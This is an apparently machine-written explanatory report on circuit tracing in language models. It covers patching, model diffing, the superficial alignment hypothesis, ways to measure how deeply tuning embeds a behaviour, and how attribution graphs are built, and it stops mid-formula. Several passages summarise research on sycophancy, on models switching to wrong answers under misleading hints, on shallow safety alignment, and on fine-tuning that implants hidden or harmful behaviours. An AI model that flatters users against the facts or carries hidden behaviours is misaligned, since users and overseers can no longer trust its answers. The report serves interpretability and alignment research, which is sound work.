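# Telling deeply integrated behaviour from behaviour added at the output stage in neural networks: what circuit tracing can show

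## How a language model reaches a decision and what further training changes

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for following, step by step, how a neural network turned a particular input into a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

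Researchers can use circuit tracing to study behaviour that a language model acquires late in training, such as refusing dangerous requests or agreeing with whatever the user has just claimed. A model might produce such behaviour through many learned steps that also serve other purposes, or through a small adjustment near the end of the network that swaps one choice of words for another. Both mechanisms can produce identical text, so researchers have to examine the network's internal computation to tell which one is at work.

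### From text to scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A chatbot produces all its text this way, so at this level a model's decision consists of giving one next token a higher probability than another at one point in the text.

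The models in this report are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A lookup table converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Gaperon, the main model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), is smaller, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

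At each token position the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads the current vector as its input and writes to the stream by adding its output. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

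Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It has several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current stream. Separate sets of learned weights determine where a head reads from and what it copies. The MLP works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of pattern-matching memory, in which each of thousands of units, called neurons, compares the stream with one learned pattern and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it responds.

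Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. At the bottom of the network, that position holds only the word "in". Attention heads have to bring the information that points towards Rome from the position of "Colosseum", because nothing else in the network moves information between positions. Heads cannot read from later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

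The output matrix, which many papers call the unembedding matrix, follows the last layer and holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final stream by a token's vector gives that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Why the last layers prove little

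Because the stream is a sum and the output matrix is linear, every logit splits into separate contributions. Write u for the output vector of some token, e for the original vector at the last position, and a and m for the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs there. Then

logit = e·u + Σ a·u + Σ m·u

with the sums running over every layer. (A normalisation step rescales the stream just before the output matrix. If one holds the scale fixed at its value for the prompt in hand, the split still works.) Each term measures how far one component directly raised or lowered the token's score, and Ferrando and colleagues call the technique direct logit attribution.

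This sum is not enough to locate a behaviour, because each term counts only what a component contributed directly. A head in layer 5 may add nothing to the logit for "Rome" and yet write a vector that an MLP in layer 28 converts into a large increase in that logit. The increase is counted under layer 28, so the last few layers can supply most of the score for "Rome" even if the fact about the Colosseum is not stored there.

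Ferrando and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer with two linear layers. Multiplying out its equation gives four routes from input to output: directly, through layer 1 alone, through layer 2 alone, and through both layers in order. Each additional layer doubles the number of routes. All the routes end at the same output matrix, so a result must be present in the residual stream at the end whether it took one step or twenty to compute. We should therefore expect to find a behaviour in the last layers, regardless of where the model computed it.

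### Ablation, patching and the logit difference

Researchers find out which components a decision depends on by changing activity inside the network and observing the output. Ablation removes a component's activity, either by setting it to zero or by substituting its average over many prompts. Patching replaces it with the same component's activity from a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching in most situations because it is more selective. The Colosseum prompt is in English, mentions a landmark and needs a location as its answer, and ablating a component that matters for any of these will disturb the answer. Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes only the language.

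The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one candidate token minus that of another. In an invented example, the Colosseum prompt gives "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 10. The difference is 4, which softmax converts into odds of e⁴, about 55 to 1, in favour of Rome. Rerunning the prompt with one MLP's output copied from the Louvre run changes the logits to 12 and 11, which reduces the difference to 1 and the odds to less than 3 to 1. If the unpatched Louvre prompt gives a difference of −4, the two prompts are 8 units apart, and this one patch covers 3 of them.

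Probabilities would be a worse measure because contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. For example, suppose a component always adds 2 to the logit for "Rome". If we count only the two city tokens, this raises Rome's probability from 50% to 88% when the cities start level. When Rome already leads by 4, it raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%, and the component would look irrelevant on a chart of probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that the logit difference also rises when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit, which can be caught by checking the two logits separately.

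What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying activity from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activity was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the two results can differ, using an imaginary two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit for "Prize".

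When an experimenter runs this circuit on two random words and restores the neuron's normal value, the circuit outputs "Prize" again. Restoring only the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. These results don't show that the whole behaviour is in the late neuron, because the neuron's normal value already reflects everything the earlier layer did in the normal run. The reverse experiment, which puts disrupted values into the normal run, shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. That experiment can mislead in circuits where either of two components can do the job alone, because disrupting one of them changes nothing.

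Path patching is a finer tool that lets the altered activity reach only one chosen later component. It can show whether an early component affects the output only through a later one, or affects it directly while the later one boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching cannot tell these two arrangements apart, and the distinction is useful when studying a behaviour that further training has strengthened.

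### Neurons and features

Layers and heads are coarse units, since each does many unrelated jobs across different texts. Neurons are finer, but they have a reputation for mixing meanings. In one well-known case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adopts, is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron serves many concepts. To undo the mixing, researchers train an auxiliary network to re-describe the activity using a much larger set of units, called sparse features, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero at any one moment. The paper's largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, of which typically only a hundred or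 so are active at a given token. Many match something a person can name, such as being in the middle of an acronym. Features from one kind of auxiliary network, the transcoder, are the building blocks of attribution graphs, which map the steps behind a single output token.

Some researchers now think the field stopped using neurons as units of analysis too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In a reply, *LLMs are not already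 clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A circuit made of neurons may therefore be very large even if each neuron in it can be understood.

Circuits can be traced through either neurons or features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace them directly through neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and Ameisen and colleagues say that their method also gives useful results with neurons in place of features.

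### Base models and tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as in an exam paper. Further training, or fine-tuning, turns the base model into a tuned model that people can use. The most common form is instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of following instructions. Developers often add later stages that reward preferred answers.

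A tuned model starts from the weights of its base model and normally keeps the same layers, heads and neurons. Researchers can therefore run both on the same prompt and compare them part by part, which they call model diffing. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes model diffing as a young field without agreed methods. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter weights at every depth, so researchers can't tell from the procedure alone where the important changes will be.

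Much of what a tuned model does comes from pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base and tuned models in four respects and finds little change in how they store factual knowledge or in an internal direction that tracks whether a statement is true. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares models neuron by neuron after fine-tuning has given them hidden or harmful behaviours, and concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

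*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B produce similar activity at every depth on ordinary web text, but diverge in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. The paper hypothesises that early layers handle parsing and grammar, which both versions need, while later layers handle the functions that instruction tuning targets. The pattern would fit a change confined to the output stage, but it could also come from an earlier change, because the residual stream is a running total of what each layer adds. A gap that appears at layer 35 may have begun as a slight change at layer 8 that the layers in between built up.

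*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports such an early change. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. The experiment gave the base and tuned models multiple-choice questions with matched phrasing and measured how strongly each attention head affected the logit difference. The base model already had the mechanism. Tuning left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged and strengthened early heads that carry the user's opinion. The ten strongest of these in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. That comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because the ten heads were chosen by their strength after tuning. A line fitted to the early heads' effects in the two models has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase.

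Tuning built no new mechanism here, but the boost comes early, so every later layer works on an altered input. Neither "training only adjusted the output" nor "training taught the model a new way to decide" describes this well. Whenever a tuned model behaves differently from its base model, the question is whether tuning changed how the model reaches the decision or only the last step.

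## What "integrated" and "superficial" can mean

Researchers describe the effects of training as deep, shallow, integrated or superficial, but they have no agreed definition of any of these words, so the same behaviour could be superficial by one standard and deep by another. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) counts as superficial whatever a base model can acquire by retraining its output matrix alone. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) judges how deeply a model believes an implanted fact by whether the fact generalises, withstands challenge and resembles genuine knowledge inside the network.

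### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the later stages of training, teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a few examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, then asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other chatbots. The workers rated its answers as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

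Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in individual tokens. They had a tuned model write an answer, gave the base model the same text up to each point, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to safety disclaimers. Lin and colleagues also got base models to act as assistants without any training, by putting three example answers in the prompt.

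The token comparison overstates how similarly the two models behave, because at every position the base model is continuing text that the tuned model wrote. Once an answer has opened with "I cannot", either model can predict most of the rest, so a few changed tokens can determine the content of the whole answer.

The hypothesis does worse on tasks with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that formatting errors largely disappeared after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with thousands. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. A GPT-4o judge still preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time, so relying on such preferences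 would have meant missing most of what the maths training did.

Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis itself, which never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a length. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program may also use a model with weights θ, then

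complexity(task, score | θ) = length of the shortest program that, given θ, reaches the score

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one. The target score is part of the definition, so a task can be superficial at a target of 70% accuracy and far from superficial at 90%.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program sets an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights, and counted their bits, excluding the code of standard software libraries. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for the base model Olmo3-32B to solve 72.2% of school maths problems. Translation from English to French needed a similarly short program. Gaining the last few points took much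 longer programs, and the smaller SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes.

They also ran the measurement on models before and after the developers' own post-training. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while the tuned version improved little beyond about 10,000 bits. On this account, post-training mostly reduces the information needed to use existing abilities, although the post-training data included training examples for the same benchmark, which may explain part of the drop. The method also doesn't estimate a task's complexity without a model or set a threshold below which a program counts as short.

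Program length also doesn't determine where in the network a change acts. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, which enter at the bottom of the network and can influence every layer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives an example with training instead of prompting. It studies how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. After training on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing such hints, a base model did this in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The small dataset carried very little information, but it switched on a substantial mechanism that pretraining had already built, involving attention heads in the middle and late layers.

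### Depth in layers and depth in the response

"Depth" has two meanings in this literature. Layer depth is how many of the network's layers take part in a behaviour when it computes a single token, and how early in those layers the behaviour starts. Token depth is how many of a response's tokens the training affects. Since the network runs through all its layers for every token, we can't infer much about one kind of depth from the other. For example, a filter applied to the final scores could alter all 500 tokens of an answer, while a change in layer 5 could alter only the first token.

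Lin and colleagues' finding that tuned and base models differ most near the start of a response concerns token depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports a result about token depth, from a comparison of a staged training method with standard training on preferred answers. At positions 20 to 100 of a response, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly. Its effect lasted longer, but the comparison cannot show which layers produced it.

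The internal activity can also differ from the output in this respect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. A simple classifier could recognise harmful responses from the activity at those tokens, and it did so more easily the longer the response had run. The activity at the response's own last token gave a much weaker signal. A safety behaviour could therefore fade from the text after a few words while the information it needs keeps building up inside the network. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may have other kinds of depth, such as whether it survives further training.

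### Five things to measure

Layer depth is still too vague to test. Researchers can separate it into location, upstream dependence, breadth and sharing. They can also add a fifth property, resistance, which describes what happens when someone tries to remove the behaviour.

Location is how late in the network a change sits. A change is late if moving only the tuned model's late layers into the base model reproduces it, and earlier if the early or middle layers are needed. In *The Convergence Gap*, Yifan Zhou (2026) ran a similar test to study how soon a model settles on its next token. Zhou decoded a prediction from every layer and measured its distance from the model's final prediction. In six pairs of models, the tuned version settled later. Moving late MLPs from tuned to base models increased the distance near the end of the network by 0.34 nats (a unit for comparing probability distributions),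 while moving early or middle MLPs slightly reduced it. Zhou adds that the late MLPs may still depend on earlier layers, so this result does not show that they are a self-contained module.

Upstream dependence is how much a learned late change relies on changes that the model learned in earlier layers. In *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026), the same researcher measures it by cutting both models at one layer and recombining the halves. Let Y(state, stack) be the logit difference between the tuned model's preferred token and the base model's, where "state" names the model that ran up to the cut and "stack" the model that ran after it. Then

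effect on base state = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

effect on tuned state = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

upstream dependence = effect on tuned state − effect on base state

A clearly positive result means the late change works better after the tuned model's own early layers, which counts towards integration. A result near zero means it works about as well on what the base model already computes. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the late layers added 0.76 logits on the base state and 2.44 on the tuned state, a dependence of 1.68. But in OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 logits on the base state and 3.28 on the tuned state for maths prompts, so their large learned effect hardly depended on changes learned in earlier layers.

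Upstream dependence can differ between models that produce the same output. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses, but one model received its formatting instructions in ordinary words and the other in made-up codes. Using codes raised upstream dependence by 5.56 logits in one model family and 4.18 in another.

Breadth is how many separate routes carry the behaviour. A behaviour is broad if disabling any one route leaves it mostly intact, and sets of components with no members in common can each produce it. It is narrow if removing one small set abolishes it and a new search finds no substitute. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a search after removing the circuit that handles whether something is alive. The search found no strong compact backup, although it could have missed a more scattered one.

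Routes are hard to count. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that two ways of testing the same neurons, zeroing them and patching in their values from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that implement the same function, so a long list of circuits may overstate how many distinct mechanisms a model has.

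Sharing is the extent to which the behaviour uses features that also serve other behaviours and contexts. It is high if disabling those features disrupts several behaviours in related ways, and low if it disrupts only the one behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks, working out who receives an object in a sentence and naming the colour of an object in a list, and found that about 78% of the attention heads in one task's circuit also served the other.

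Overlap in components can overstate how much processing tasks share. In a case study from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), six tasks had 17 components in common, but 14 of these were whole MLP blocks, which are too coarse to show that the tasks share features. Tasks may also use the same components only because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison of two yes-or-no tasks.

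Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they tested whether the shared heads cause the behaviour. They used four kinds of misleading hint, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer. In three of five models, resetting the same eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers across all four kinds, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. This mechanism is narrow, since eight heads account for most of the effect, but it is shared across different kinds of hint.

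A behaviour is resistant if it persists under both pressure and attempts to remove it. Pressure comes through the prompt, as rewording, argument, or an instruction to think again. Removal acts on the network itself, through further training or the deletion of components. A behaviour that disappears when the wording changes or after brief retraining is not resistant. Slocum and colleagues test something close to this in implanted beliefs. Resistance to argument is weak evidence of integration by itself, because a crude mechanism that never processes the argument will also be unaffected by it.

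### Four mechanisms with the same output

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many painkiller tablets are safe to take. The base model would have given a number, but the tuned model starts with "Please" and recommends asking a pharmacist. Here are four hypothetical mechanisms that could produce the word "Please".

An output filter raises the logit for "Please" whenever tokens typical of doses, such as "mg", rank near the top of the final scores.

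A chat reflex begins in layer 3 of 32, where one attention head attends from the marker that opens the assistant's turn to the name of a drug and writes a vector that directly raises the logit for "Please". Later layers do not change that vector.

A late rule consists of a single neuron in layer 30. The model already has features from pretraining for medical danger, uncertain advice and a reader who may act on the answer, and it uses them when it summarises news or writes fiction. When all three are active, the new neuron raises the logit for "Please".

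A role goal changes how the early and middle layers represent the assistant. They now carry a representation of keeping the user from harm, and many later components use it to choose words, whether the question is about tablets, wiring or mountain walks.

| Mechanism | Location | Upstream dependence | Breadth | Sharing | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | After the last layer | Near zero | One route | None | Ignores argument; fails if the dose tokens change; easy to delete |
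| Chat reflex | Layer 3 | Near zero | One route | None | Fails without the chat markers; easy to delete |
| Late rule | Layer 30 | Near zero | Many inputs, one final step | High for its inputs, none for the neuron | Survives rewording; easy to delete |
| Role goal | Early and middle layers | Positive | Many routes | High | Survives rewording and single deletions; may fail in another role |

Ranked by location alone, the chat reflex would be the most integrated of the four because it starts earliest, but it is little more than a link between a drug name and a word. Its upstream dependence is near zero simply because tuning did not change the late layers, so swapping them has no effect. Anyone reporting upstream dependence should also report how much tuning changed the late layers.

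Removing the chat format may not distinguish the reflex from the role goal. It would stop the reflex, but it might also stop the role goal, since without the format the model may no longer represent itself as the assistant. An experimenter could instead keep the format and ask about a danger that involves no drug. The model should still give a warning if the behaviour comes from the role goal, but not if it comes from the reflex.

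### Is the late rule superficial?

The late rule and the output filter are nearly the same in location, upstream dependence and ease of deletion, but they respond to different things. If a user asks about an unfamiliar medicine, or asks in another language, the late rule should still work as long as the model recognises the danger, while the filter will work only if the usual dose tokens happen to score highly.

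On one view, the late rule is superficial because tuning added only one neuron, and deleting it restores the base model. Everything sophisticated about the behaviour existed before tuning and would remain after the neuron was deleted. The rule would also be superficial under Chen and colleagues' definition if a retrained output matrix could imitate the neuron. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficiality to what a linear output layer can extract, but the addition is also tiny by their measure.

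The opposing view is that a behaviour includes everything that determines when it occurs. The neuron adds a link to "Please", but dozens of earlier layers compute whether the situation is dangerous. This is consistent with the near-zero upstream dependence, because that measure detects only reliance on changes that tuning made upstream, whereas the late rule relies on upstream computation that tuning left unchanged. Patching in the layer-29 state from a harmless question would reveal this reliance.

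*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) supports this view's point about generalisation. Laubrock fine-tuned a model on ordinary conversations plus 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as written by a human or an AI. The model became good at judging news but did worse than chance on short chat messages. Its answers on individual chats correlated (0.68) with the output of a classifier that Laubrock had fitted to the base model's internal activity on news. Training had connected the model's answer to a distinction the base model already represented, and that distinction determined its answers on unfamiliar texts, including the mistakes.

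The late rule is superficial if we judge it by what tuning added or how easily someone could remove it. But to predict what the tuned model will do with a new prompt, we need to understand the features the neuron reads, and calling the behaviour superficial would lead us to overlook them.

Real models may not fit the invented case neatly. Laubrock also asked base models whether negated statements were true, for example that a city is not in a certain country. Classifiers could identify the correct answer perfectly from every model's internal activity, yet the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered badly, and Apertus tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, fixed the problem in both models. The fix depended on layers 9 to 16 of 32, well before the end of the network, even though it looks like a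 new rule using information the model already had.

The repair also worked differently in the two models. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning mostly improved the representation of the statement, which the base model's later layers could already use. Copying only the tuned model's activity at the statement's own tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, fine-tuning mostly changed how the later computation uses the representation. The same kind of patch never transferred more than 23%, while patching the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, transferred 96% by layer 10.

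## Building an attribution graph for one decision

Breadth and sharing are properties of routes and features, so measuring them requires knowing which features took part in a decision and how they affected one another. An attribution graph shows this for one output token on one prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs, and its edges are the direct effects of some nodes on others. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method by extending an approach that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) introduced in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

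The MLPs are the main obstacle to drawing such a graph. Their neurons respond nonlinearly, so if ten earlier features feed into one MLP, there is no single correct way to divide its output among them. Sparse autoencoders, the most common auxiliary networks in this field, don't help much because they describe the activity at one point in the model but not the computation between points. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation.

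### Training the cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has a set of features for every layer of the model. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream entering the MLP in layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) for the list of feature activations in that layer. The encoder computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

Each row of the matrix E(ℓ) is one feature's encoder vector, the direction in the stream that the feature responds to. Multiplying the row by the stream gives the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU then sets the activation to zero if the pre-activation is below a threshold, and to the pre-activation otherwise.

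The decoder tries to reproduce y(ℓ), the true output of the MLP in layer ℓ. Its estimate is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

where D(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that features in layer k write to layer ℓ. A feature in layer 5 has one decoder vector for layer 5, another for layer 6, and so on up to the last layer. It can therefore contribute to the output of layer 20 without any feature in between, which makes the resulting graphs shorter.

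Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the estimates are from the true MLP outputs:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

The sparsity loss keeps most features at zero:

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d(i)‖ · a(i)), summed over all features i in all layers

Here d(i) is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so with c = 1 the penalty for a feature is almost the same whether its activation times its decoder length is 3 or 30. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. Including the decoder length prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

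Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for 18L, an 18-layer research model that had only been pretrained, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. The largest for Haiku was trained on about 16 billion tokens. They used a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data for Haiku's CLT because Haiku is a fine-tuned model.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

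The replacement model is the original model with the trained CLT substituted for the MLPs. At each layer, the program computes the CLT's features from the current stream and replaces the MLP's output with the CLT's estimate. Attention works as before. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers, where they can grow. The largest replacement model for 18L chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

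To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the true output of every MLP. Then, Ameisen and colleagues explain, they make three changes:

- They replace the MLPs with the CLT, as before.
- They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values.
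- At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's estimate.

The local replacement model now exactly matches the original model's internal activity and logits. This doesn't show that the features describe the model correctly, because the error terms supply whatever the CLT missed. Even a CLT whose features never activated would give a perfect match, because the error terms would supply the MLPs' entire output.

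Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. The local model matches the original when no features are changed, but the two may respond differently once someone changes a feature. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which they respond alike, and researchers have to test for it separately.

These changes make the interactions between features linear, leaving each feature's own threshold as the only nonlinear step. A transformer has nonlinear operations in its MLPs, in the softmax that sets each head's attention weights, and in normalisation. With the attention weights fixed, a head only multiplies vectors by constant matrices and adds them up. With the normalisation factors fixed, normalisation only divides by a constant. The features that replace the MLPs write to the residual stream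 in proportion to their activations. Doubling one feature's activation therefore doubles its direct contribution to the pre-activation of every later feature.

This means the graph can't explain why a head attended to "Dallas", although it can include the information that the head carried from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

### What an edge measures

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

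edge(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is called a virtual weight, because no single number in the original model corresponds to it. The virtual weight measures how well the vectors that s writes line up with the direction to which t responds, after the residual stream and the attention heads have carried them from one feature to the other. In full,

w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e(t), summed over layers ℓ from the layer of s to the layer just before t

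Here d(s,ℓ) is the decoder vector that s writes to layer ℓ, e(t) is the encoder vector of t, and J(ℓ) is a matrix that sums all the linear paths from layer ℓ to t. At each layer, a path either continues along the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by its attention weight and by the matrix that determines what it copies. J(ℓ) excludes paths through other features, because other edges represent them.

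Suppose a "Texas" feature in layer 10 is active at the last position of a prompt, and a "Dallas" feature in layer 2 is active at the position of "Dallas". (All the numbers here are invented.) One attention head connects the two positions with an attention weight of 0.5, and what it copies from the "Dallas" feature has a dot product of 0.6 with the "Texas" feature's encoder vector. This path has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. For a second head, the attention weight is 0.2 and the dot product is 0.5, which adds 0.1. If there are no other paths, the virtual weight is 0.4. The "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4, so the edge is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

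The "Texas" feature also receives input from elsewhere:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "European cities" feature | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Original token vectors | | | 0.1 |
| Error terms | | | 0.4 |
| Total (pre-activation) | | | 2.2 |

The incoming edges add up to the pre-activation exactly, with nothing left over. If the feature's threshold is 1, it activates at 2.2.

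An edge can differ from the amount that the target would lose if someone removed the source. Without the "State" feature, the "Texas" feature's pre-activation falls to 1.6, which is still above the threshold, so its activation drops by 0.6, the same as the edge. Without the "Dallas" feature, the pre-activation falls to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the "Texas" feature switches off. Its activation drops by 2.2, which is more than the edge of 1.6.

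The part of a virtual weight that runs straight along the residual stream is the same for every prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues tried using it to map the whole model at once. They found the results hard to interpret. Millions of features share the stream, so two features that are never active on the same text can still have a large virtual weight between them, which they call interference. A graph for one prompt largely avoids this problem because it includes only features that were active on that prompt, but for the same reason it can't show whether the model uses the same mechanism on other prompts.

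### Nodes, pruning and supernodes

An attribution graph has four types of node. Embedding nodes stand for the prompt's tokens as they enter the network. Each feature node stands for one active feature at one token position, so a feature active at three positions has three nodes. Error nodes stand for the error terms, one for each layer and position. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any route traced back to one ends there. Output nodes stand for the logits of candidate next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include enough candidates to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten, and usually need fewer than three.

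To calculate the edges, a program starts at a target node and works backwards through the original model, treating the MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants. One backward pass gives all the edges into that node. The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, too many to read, so the next step is pruning.

The pruning program scores each node by its influence on the output through direct and indirect routes. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales the inputs to each node to add up to 1. In the table, the absolute values sum to 3.2, so the "Dallas" feature supplies half of the input to the "Texas" feature. If the "Texas" feature supplies 40% of the input to the "Austin" logit, the "Dallas" feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% through the "Texas" feature. A direct edge from the "Dallas" feature to the logit that supplies 5% of the logit's input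 would bring the total to 25%.

If A is the matrix of all the rescaled edges, A² contains the strengths of all two-edge routes, A³ those of all three-edge routes, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

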